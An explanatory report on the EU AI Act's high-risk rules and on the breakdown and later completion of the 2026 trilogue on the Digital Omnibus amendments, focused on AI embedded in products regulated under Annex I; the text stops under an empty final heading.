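# The failed EU talks of 28 April 2026 on amending the AI Act

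## What does the AI Act require of high-risk AI, and how does the EU amend a law?

On 28 April 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and for the governments of the EU's member states tried to agree on amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The talks ended without a deal after about twelve hours. The negotiators had already agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk AI, but they disagreed over whether AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, should remain directly subject to the Act's rules. They reached a deal on 7 May. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have started to apply.

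The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It classifies AI by the risk it poses. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets transparency rules for some systems. Most AI faces few obligations or none. High-risk systems, the subject of the April 2026 dispute, rank just below the banned practices. Companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet requirements such as those on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight.

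### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes by which an AI system can be high-risk, one of which is based on product safety law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and if the same law requires an outside body to assess that product before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces this provision in its unamended form. If the law lets the maker assess the product without an outside body, an AI component in it does not become high-risk this way. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general guide to the law, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk system embedded in a product. Annex I has two sections, and the Act's requirements apply directly only to the products in Section A.

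Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, whether or not a product safety law covers it. These uses include CV sorting for recruiters, credit scoring, exam marking and remote biometric identification. Such systems are called stand-alone high-risk systems.

A system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk category if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals. Product-embedded systems have no comparable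 exemption and are high-risk whenever the two conditions of Article 6(1) hold, so their classification depends heavily on the meaning of "safety component". The original definition, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the law, covers any part that fulfils a safety function and any part whose failure would endanger people or property.

### The duties, and how a company shows that it meets them

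The Act divides obligations between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. For example, the manufacturer of a surgical robot is a provider, and a hospital that uses the robot is a deployer.

Most of the obligations fall on providers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, they must continuously identify and reduce risks, use relevant and representative data for training and testing, draw up technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs its own operation. The system must also allow for human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 16, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, also requires providers to have a quality management system and comply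 with the Act's registration rules. Before selling the AI system, they must put it through a conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a shorter list of duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people.

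These requirements are broad. A company may know that its data must be representative but not how much testing will satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. They are European technical standards that turn legal requirements into steps engineers can carry out and check. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. It can comply another way, but then it has to prove that it meets the requirement without the help of that presumption.

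People wanted to change the AI Act's timetable because the standards for high-risk AI were late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

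A conformity assessment checks, before a system is sold, whether it meets the requirements. The provider carries out the assessment alone for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every stand-alone category except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* describes this procedure as one of internal control "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing and certification company, that a national authority has designated to carry out outside assessments.

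For AI in Section A products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The current wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this arrangement and lets the notified bodies that already inspect such products assess the AI too. So the seller of CV-sorting software can certify itself, while the maker of a surgical robot answers to an outside body under both laws. The April dispute is about whether applying the AI Act on top of the product's own law adds protection or only paperwork.

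### The original calendar

The Act takes effect in stages. Under its original Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, and most of the rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models and penalties applied from 2 August 2025. Everything else was to apply from 2 August 2026, except Article 6(1) and its corresponding obligations, which would apply from 2 August 2027. The deadline was therefore August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for those embedded in products.

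Many reports wrongly gave 2 August 2026 as the date for both kinds of high-risk AI. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Stalls in Final Hours*, a post for companies building AI, did so when it set out what the amendments would change. The Council's press release on the final adoption, which appears in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, also gave that date for the high-risk provisions without distinguishing between the two. The mistake is easy to make because 2 August 2026 is the Act's general date and the exception takes up a single line. When the talks failed, a seller of hiring software had about three months before its obligations began, while a manufacturer with AI in a medical device, the kind of product in dispute, had about fifteen.

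### How the EU amends a law

The Commission may adjust some details of the Act by itself, but any other change requires a new regulation. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the same text.

Only the Commission can propose a law that amends an existing one. It published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 (an omnibus is a single law that amends several others). Advisory bodies then give non-binding opinions. The Committee of the Regions delivered its opinion on 7 May 2026, the same day the negotiators reached a deal.

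The Council and Parliament each settle their own negotiating position, or mandate. The Council does this in Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. In Parliament, the responsible committees prepare a position and the full assembly votes on it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) dates the Council's mandate for the AI Act talks to 13 March 2026 and Parliament's to 26 March. In Parliament, the committees for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) shared the work. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the plenary vote as 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions.

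Once both mandates are in place, trilogues can begin. A trilogue is a closed meeting in which small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission work towards a common text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. The formal procedure allows up to three readings, in which Parliament and the Council exchange amended texts, and trilogues are meant to let them agree at the first. Officials do much of the drafting between meetings and leave the hard political points to the negotiators. The meeting of 28 April was the second political trilogue on the Omnibus. The law firm Ropes & Gray had written in *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway* that a deal was possible that day, with formal adoption by July, a timetable it called unusually fast for the EU.

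A trilogue deal is provisional. Coreper and the parliamentary committees have to endorse it, and specialist lawyers check the wording in all the official languages. Parliament then votes in plenary, and the Council adopts the text by qualified majority (at least 55 per cent of the member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population). The two institutions sign it, and it is published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June. Footnotes in the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), give both dates; the European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May, which matches neither vote. The Omnibus was signed on 8 July and published on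 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

The amendment entered into force 81 days after the deal of 7 May, although both institutions were hurrying. Until then, the old text of the AI Act remained the law, including its deadline of 2 August 2026.

Negotiators in a trilogue also follow the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. They go through a proposal point by point and settle what they can, but each settled point stays provisional until they agree on the whole text. This protects them when they trade concessions. Parliament may accept the Council's wording on one article in return for its own on another, and without the rule the Council could keep the first article and reject the second.

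In April this understanding tied together two largely unrelated matters. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Parliament and the member states already agreed on postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those embedded in products. Conventus Law likewise attributed the breakdown to the assessment of AI in Annex I products, not to the delay. But the dates and the product rules were in one proposal, so the dates had no legal force while the product rules were unsettled. The understanding is a convention, not a treaty requirement. Parliament and the Council could have passed the dates as a separate law if both had wanted to, though whichever side wanted more on products would have lost its best leverage by agreeing. They ultimately passed the dates and the product rules as one package.

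### The negotiators

In Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work on each proposal, drafts Parliament's position and heads the negotiating team. The Omnibus had two rapporteurs because two committees shared it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), acted for the internal market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew, acted for the civil liberties committee. They described their task slightly differently in the June plenary debate. Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara spoke of extending some timelines and "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

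Other political groups follow a proposal through shadow rapporteurs, who take part in the talks and can obstruct a deal they dislike. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, was one of them. Kokalari and McNamara were the co-rapporteurs for the Omnibus. Bracy calls Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, but his co-rapporteur role was on the original Act.

Cyprus negotiated for the Council because it held the six-month rotating presidency in the first half of 2026. The presidency represents all 27 governments and works within a mandate from their ambassadors in Coreper. If Parliament asks for something beyond that mandate, the presidency must go back to the ambassadors and find a majority for it. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, spoke for the presidency when the Council adopted the law in June.

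The Commission has no vote in a trilogue. It defends its proposal, suggests wording and tries to broker compromises, and it can withdraw the proposal if Parliament and the Council change it fundamentally. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, was politically responsible for the Omnibus.

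## What did the Commission propose, and what was agreed before 28 April?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk AI because much of what companies needed in order to comply did not yet exist. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) blamed late harmonised standards, missing guidance and member states' slow progress in naming the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that carry out outside assessments. By late April 2026 Parliament and the Council had accepted the postponement and agreed on its length, but had rejected the Commission's method for setting the start date and several of its other changes.

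### Why the rules were not ready to apply

By 28 April 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were a year behind their original schedule and had not finished the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. Parliament had warned in March, in *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, that key standards might not be final by 2 August 2026.

The Commission was also behind with its own work and was still preparing guidelines on how to decide whether a system is high-risk, how to apply the high-risk requirements, and how the AI Act fits together with the Machinery Regulation.

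Some governments wanted more time to set up national supervision, for which the deadline had passed in August 2025. Germany suggested an extension, or a pause before the Commission starts infringement proceedings against late countries. Ireland asked the other governments to consider the idea, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Delays in setting up supervision also mattered to companies, because a company that needs an outside assessment cannot get one if no qualified body has the authority to carry it out.

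The Commission's evidence came largely from consultations. Its call for evidence in September and October 2025 drew 513 responses, and a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies drew 106. According to Niestadt, several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for one. Small companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler ways to comply rather than changes to the law.

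The Commission estimated that the amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The largest part of this, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The delayed timetable would account for between €68 million and €204 million.

### A start date that depended on a Commission decision

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and to product-embedded systems twelve months after that decision. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. The longest possible delay from the original dates was sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for embedded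 ones.

If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 December 2026, the rules would have started on 1 June 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, and on 1 December 2027 for embedded ones, such as AI in a surgical robot. If it had taken the decision on 1 October 2027, the six-month and twelve-month periods would have ended on 1 April 2028 and 1 October 2028. Both are later than the final dates, so the final dates would have applied instead. The Commission could have brought the rules forward only by deciding before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems and before 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

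The proposal left the Commission a lot of discretion. The supporting measures could include harmonised standards, guidelines, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself adopts). But it did not specify how many standards had to be ready, or whether guidelines alone would be enough. Two companies reading it in early 2026 could reasonably have expected start dates several months apart.

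The start date also determines which systems have to comply at all. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission proposed to clarify that a maker that lawfully sells one unit before the start date may go on selling identical ones without new obligations. So a company that first sold a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could keep selling it outside the high-risk rules as long as its design stayed the same. Under the original calendar, that program would have had to comply from its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may also matter less for software that developers often rework, although only significant design changes count.

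### Objections to the delay, and the replies

Before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions called on it in an open letter to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the EU's data protection rules. After publication, the European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the delay and said the changes went far beyond targeted modification. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, and its partner LobbyControl also regretted the delay and called the wider package an attack on digital rights.

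Postponement would most obviously affect the people whom these systems assess. Someone whose job application goes through hiring software would wait up to sixteen months longer for the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight to apply. The Commission answered that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter the range of regulated systems or the requirements themselves. That is true once the requirements apply, but it does not cover the months before then, or the systems that companies could put on the market during those months and then keep selling.

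Supporters of the delay argued that requirements are of little use when nobody can say how to meet them. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted standards and practical guidance to be available before the rules applied. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for a full year between the publication of standards and the start of the rules, which was more than the Commission had offered. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the delay reasonable. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, backed linking the start of the rules to the standards in an opinion of 18 March 2026.

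The disagreement is about how much a company can do without standards. It can start on risk management, documentation and human oversight, but it cannot be confident that an inspector will accept the result. A large manufacturer with a compliance department can handle that uncertainty more easily than a firm of twenty people. The case for delay is therefore strongest for small companies, though the proposal gave everyone the same extra time.

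Critics also complained that the Commission had published no impact assessment. The Commission said the changes were technical and there were no real policy options to compare. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there are alternatives. There clearly were alternatives, since Parliament and the Council had both replaced the Commission's mechanism with a different one within four months.

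The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. It came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the general aim of fixing the Act's implementation problems, but opposed the change to companies' AI literacy duty and the plan to end registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. They also wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias.

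The opinion influenced both negotiating positions. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, compared the two and noted that Parliament and the Council had narrowed or removed several of the Commission's simplifications in line with the authorities' concerns. Objections to the delay itself had much less effect, and both institutions accepted it at its maximum length.

### Why both institutions preferred fixed dates

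The governments turned against the conditional mechanism in February. Their comments on a first compromise text from the Cypriot presidency ran to 226 pages, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Several objected that the Commission's power to start the rules early would create legal uncertainty. Greece suggested that the rules for all high-risk systems start in December 2027, while the Czech Republic suggested August 2028. Austria wanted a fixed timetable but was open to a later start for fines, which would have let the duties take effect while giving companies some protection from fines for mistakes.

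Cyprus then removed the mechanism from its second text and made the Commission's two final dates the start dates. Denmark welcomed this in its written comments, although it wanted the Commission to publish guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Parliament's committees gave almost the same reason in March when they chose the same dates.

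Under the Commission's plan, a company selling credit-scoring software would not have known whether its obligations began in spring or December 2027, and it might have had only six months' notice to finish its documentation and conformity assessment. Its customers, such as banks, would have faced the same problem because deployers have their own duties. A fixed date lets companies plan contracts and hiring.

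Fixed dates did not solve the problem of late standards, because the rules start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. The same was true of the Commission's plan, whose final dates did not depend on a decision. The fixed dates were the latest that the Commission had proposed, so companies gained certainty and gave up nothing, while the people the Act is supposed to protect lost the chance of an earlier start.

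CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had proposed the same fixed dates. This match is weak evidence of lobbying success, because both dates were already in the Commission's text and governments had their own reasons for wanting certainty.

### The two negotiating mandates

The member states' ambassadors adopted the Council's negotiating mandate in Coreper on 13 March 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. In its press release, which appears in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council said the mandate broadly kept the thrust of the Commission's proposal. It did so on the delay and the relief for smaller companies, but the Council moved back towards the existing Act on several other points, including by restoring the registration duty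 and the stricter test for using sensitive data.

The Council also made some additions. It gave national authorities until 2 December 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes where companies can test AI before selling it. It required the Commission to explain how makers of regulated products can meet the high-risk requirements with as little extra work as possible. It also proposed a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

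Spain had pushed for that ban. Several governments agreed with the aim but were worried about delays. Belgium did not want the ban to delay the rest of the Omnibus. Finland opposed anything that would push adoption closer to August, including new prohibited practices, because companies and public bodies needed to know well in advance which rules would apply.

Parliament acted a few days after the Council. Its internal market and civil liberties committees adopted their joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament confirmed the mandate on 26 March by 569 to 45. These majorities gave the negotiators a strong position, but depended on a compromise between groups that wanted different things from the law. Kokalari, the centre-right rapporteur, stressed removing overlaps between the AI Act and product safety laws. Her liberal co-rapporteur, McNamara, highlighted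 the ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images.

Parliament's version of the ban exempted systems with effective safeguards that stop users from creating such images, according to *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's summary of the adopted amendments. Without an exception like this, a ban could cover general image generators that someone might misuse despite the developer's precautions.

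### Positions on the eve of the talks

Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* describes a working document of 15 April that contained a number of points negotiators and their staff had agreed, mostly on technical details. The Council of the European Union was still revising its position, and its *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) dates from 17 April.

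The table compares the Commission's proposal with the two mandates of March. The last column draws mainly on *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman's review of the three positions shortly before the talks. "Settled" means that Parliament and the Council wanted the same thing, though nothing was binding until they agreed on the whole law.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Before 28 April |
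|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision; at the latest 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2028 (embedded) | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same as Council | Settled |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Comply by 2 February 2027 | Comply by 2 February 2027 | Comply by 2 November 2026 | Open |
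| Ban on nudification | None | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material | Ban, except for systems with effective safeguards | Settled in principle; wording open |
| AI literacy | Commission and states encourage it; companies' duty ends | Same approach as Commission | Companies keep a weaker duty to support staff literacy | Open |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | End it | Keep it, with less information | Same as Council | Settled |
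| Sensitive data to correct bias | Allow where "necessary", for all AI systems and models | Restore strict necessity; other systems only exceptionally | Similar to Council | Settled in principle; safeguards open |
| AI Office powers | Sole supervisor of systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, and of AI in very large platforms and search engines | Similar, with many exceptions for national authorities | Similar, with fewer exceptions and a call for adequate resources | Partly settled |
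| Annex I | Keep Sections A and B; adjust procedures | Keep both sections; add Commission guidance | Move all Section A laws to Section B | Open |

The agreement on registration went clearly against the Commission. It had proposed that providers that consider their systems exempt should no longer have to enter them in the EU's public database, but should document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. Authorities would have struggled to request documents about systems they didn't know existed. When the member states commented in February, France was the only government that explicitly supported ending registration. Both mandates kept the duty to register and shortened the form.

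The two institutions shared the Commission's goal of letting developers use sensitive data to detect bias, but wanted tighter limits. A developer checking whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority, for example, may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally protects closely. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to lower that test and extend the permission to other systems. In their mandates, the two institutions restored the test and allowed the wider use only for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Only Sweden had backed the Commission's version without reservations.

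The AI literacy duty divided the governments as well as the two institutions. Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to shift at least part of it to the Commission and the member states, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France thought it should stay mainly with companies. The Council's mandate followed the Commission, but several governments were closer to Parliament's view, so the presidency had some room to make concessions. Parliament had already softened its demand so that companies would have to help their staff learn about AI but not guarantee a sufficient level of knowledge.

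Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. All three institutions were willing to give existing systems extra time to comply, but they disagreed on whether that time should end in November 2026 or February 2027. Conventus Law treats this three-month difference as a secondary timing question.

The powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, were a more important issue. Everyone agreed that a single EU supervisor makes sense when one company develops both a model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot. The governments wanted their own authorities to keep control in sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance. Parliament wanted fewer exceptions. A four-column comparison of the negotiating texts,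 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows that Parliament's mandate left AI in critical infrastructure and regulated products to national authorities. Parliament also wanted the AI Office to have enough staff who understand the technology. The Commission had estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving existing staff.

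Three smaller differences concerned how the Act treats products. Parliament wanted to presume that a system meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also meets the overlapping cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act. It also wanted to clarify that an AI feature that only adds convenience or automation has a safety function only if its failure would create a safety risk, which could take some products out of the high-risk category. The Council's mandate had no equivalent of either provision. The Council had kept a single application procedure for bodies that want to assess products under both the AI Act and a sectoral law, but Parliament had deleted it. That procedure would be of little use if the AI Act no longer applied directly to those products, so the decision on it depended on what was decided about Annex I.

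The negotiators had much less common ground on Annex I. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, so that the Act's requirements would apply to machinery, medical devices, toys and other such products only through those products' own safety laws. The Council's mandate kept the annex's structure and offered manufacturers guidance, so the two sides had no smaller version of the change to use as a starting point for compromise.

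## How does the AI Act treat AI built into regulated products?

As the AI Act stood in April 2026, its high-risk requirements would apply directly to AI in factory robots and medical devices from August 2027, but not to AI in cars or aircraft. The difference came from Annex I, which listed twenty product safety laws in two sections. An AI system in a product covered by any of these laws could be high-risk. If the law was in Section A, the product's maker would have to meet both its requirements and the AI Act's. If the law was in Section B, the maker would have to follow only that law, and the Commission was supposed to add the AI requirements to it over time. Parliament wanted all twenty laws in Section B.

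### The two lists

Section A contained twelve laws, which cover machinery, toys, recreational boats and personal watercraft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood. Section B contained eight laws, which cover aviation security, civil aviation, railways, marine equipment, farm and forestry vehicles, two- and three-wheeled vehicles, and cars and other motor vehicles (two laws).

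The laws in Section A follow a common design, the New Legislative Framework. Each sets general safety goals and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The maker or a notified body then assesses the product, and the maker affixes the CE marking. The AI Act follows the same design, so its requirements fit into these procedures fairly easily. Under most Section B laws, public authorities instead approve a type of vehicle or aircraft against detailed technical rules, many of which come from international agreements. Applying the AI Act directly would have interfered with those approval systems.

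Several news reports on the April talks named connected cars among the disputed products, but cars were already in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the text, gives the Act's full title, which lists the sectoral laws that the Act amended to make the Section B arrangement work. These include Regulation 2018/858 on the approval of motor vehicles and Regulation 2019/2144 on their general safety. Parliament's amendment would not have affected AI in a car's brakes or steering. At most, it could have affected a car's wireless equipment, which can fall under the Radio Equipment Directive in Section A.

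### Section A: what a robot maker owed under the unamended Act

Suppose a company sells an industrial robot with a camera and a machine-learning model that stops the arm when a person comes near. Together, the camera and model are a safety component because someone could be injured if they fail. The component is high-risk if machinery law also requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires this for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase may not cover a model that stops learning before it goes on sale, but this example assumes that it does.

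If the robot maker buys the component from a specialist supplier but sells it as part of the robot under its own name, the AI Act treats the robot maker as the provider and imposes the provider's duties on it.

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for the system itself. The maker would have to work out how the component could fail, for example by missing someone crouching or partly hidden behind a pallet. Its training and test images would have to represent the people and conditions the robot will encounter, such as workers of different heights, in different clothing and in poor light. The component would have to log its operation and resist tampering. The instructions would have to state how accurate it is, and someone at the factory would need to be able to supervise it and intervene.

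Much of this resembles what the Machinery Regulation already requires, and several clauses of the AI Act are there to spare the maker from doing the same work twice:

- Article 8(2) makes the provider responsible for meeting both laws, but lets it build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures and files that the sectoral law already requires.
- Article 9(10) lets a provider that must manage risks under another EU law combine the two processes. The robot maker can add the crouching worker to the risk assessment it already carries out for the moving arm.
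- Article 17(3) does the same for quality management, the internal procedures by which a company controls design, testing and changes.

The last of these clauses helps medical device manufacturers more than some machinery makers. EU law requires every medical device manufacturer to have a quality management system, so they can all build on an existing one. Machinery law requires one only if the maker chooses certain assessment procedures. A robot maker that chooses a different procedure may have to set up a system solely because of the AI Act.

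Because Article 43(3) makes Articles 8 to 15 part of the sectoral conformity assessment, a machinery notified body examines the stop function against both laws in one procedure. The AI Act also lets that body see the training and test data, demand further tests and, if all other checks prove insufficient, examine the model itself. If the component fails because of its training data, the maker has to retrain it before applying again. The procedure ends with one declaration of conformity and one CE marking.

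Article 43(3) required a single assessment covering both the sectoral rules and the AI Act's requirements. Companies often described this as two assessments, but Conventus Law more accurately describes it as a combined regime in which the AI Act's requirements "layer on top" of the sectoral assessment. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" for machinery under the deal of 7 May and put the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. Savings on that scale would have to come from removing extra requirements and reducing paperwork and assessors' time within the single procedure.

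Logging is one example of the overlap. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to ensure that software-based safety systems record data about their safety decisions and that the data remain available for a year. The AI Act requires automatic logs, kept for at least six months. One well-designed log could satisfy both laws, but the maker still has to compare two sets of definitions, possibly follow two standards, and explain to the notified body how the log meets each requirement.

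A notified body that already inspects machinery could assess the AI in it only if national authorities had checked that the body met the AI Act's rules on independence and AI competence. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would also have required these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months. If too few bodies qualify, the maker of a compliant robot may be unable to get it assessed. In comments that the Council of the European Union collected in February, France proposed dropping two of the new codes that would define what a body may assess, because codes for medical devices already existed. France argued that this would reduce paperwork without lowering the level of competence required.

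Article 43(3) also limits self-assessment. Some Section A laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, let a maker avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. For a product with high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or common specifications, covering all of Articles 8 to 15. Those standards did not exist in April 2026, so makers could not have used this option had the rules applied then.

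### Section B: how the requirements reach a car

Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to Section B products. In the unamended version these were Article 6(1), which determines whether a system is high-risk, Articles 102 to 109, which amend the eight sectoral laws, and Article 112, under which the Commission reviews the Act. The provision on regulatory sandboxes also applied, but only once the AI requirements had become part of the sectoral law. The list does not include Articles 8 to 15, the duties of deployers, the reporting of serious incidents or the Act's fines.

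Articles 102 to 109 add much the same clause to each sectoral law. When the Commission adopts detailed rules under that law on AI safety components, it must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account. The clause lets the Commission adapt a requirement to the sector and sets no deadline for doing so.

The clause also has an effect only where the sectoral law gives the Commission a power to make detailed rules and the clause has been attached to that power. The Omnibus proposal attached it to more of the Commission's powers in civil aviation. Spain's aviation authority noticed that it covered the powers in Articles 27, 50 and 53 of the aviation law but not related ones in Articles 28 and 54, and asked whether the omission was deliberate or a drafting error.

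AI that brakes a car when a pedestrian steps into the road does much the same job as the robot's stop function. Articles 8 to 15 of the unamended Act did not apply directly to its maker. The car had to pass vehicle type approval, and the AI Act would affect that approval only once the Commission had written new vehicle rules that took the Act's requirements into account.

### Parliament's amendment and its safeguards

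On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a summary from a Portuguese technology institute that follows medical device law, calls this change Amendment 44. But in the joint committee report on which the plenary voted, European Parliament (2026), amendment 81 deletes Section A and amendment 82 adds its laws to Section B. Amendment 44 in that report deletes the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 43(3), which would have served no purpose without Section A.

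Parliament said it made the move because applying two sets of rules in parallel could cause overlaps, legal uncertainty and higher costs without protecting anyone better. The rapporteurs do not mention the move in their explanatory statement, although they list smaller changes, such as those on AI literacy and sandboxes. The move may therefore have come late, as part of the bargaining between political groups.

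Parliament gave robots and medical devices the same treatment as cars, but it also added twelve articles to the AI Act, numbered 110a to 110l, each of which amends one sectoral law. Under these articles, whenever a product contained high-risk AI, the "relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 would count as essential requirements of the sectoral law, which are the binding safety goals a product must meet before it goes on sale. A robot maker would therefore have had to meet the AI requirements under machinery law, without the Commission first having to write new rules.

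The articles would also have let the Commission amend the essential requirements by delegated act after consulting authorities, notified bodies, civil society and industry. For high-risk AI, the Commission would have had to take the AI Act's requirements into account without going beyond them. It could, for example, have spelled out what representative data means for a robot's camera.

These safeguards make it misleading to call Parliament's text an exemption from the AI requirements, though they had weaknesses:

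- The text did not define which requirements were "relevant". A robot maker and an inspector could have disagreed about whether all of Articles 8 to 15 applied.
- Five of the twelve laws are directives, which generally bind companies only through national legislation. Parliament set no date by which member states had to put the new clause into their own law.
- For toys, Parliament moved the old 2009 directive to Section B but attached the safeguard to the 2025 regulation that replaces it, which applies only from 2030. High-risk AI in toys could have gone without the safeguard for about two years after August 2028.

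### The robot under both texts

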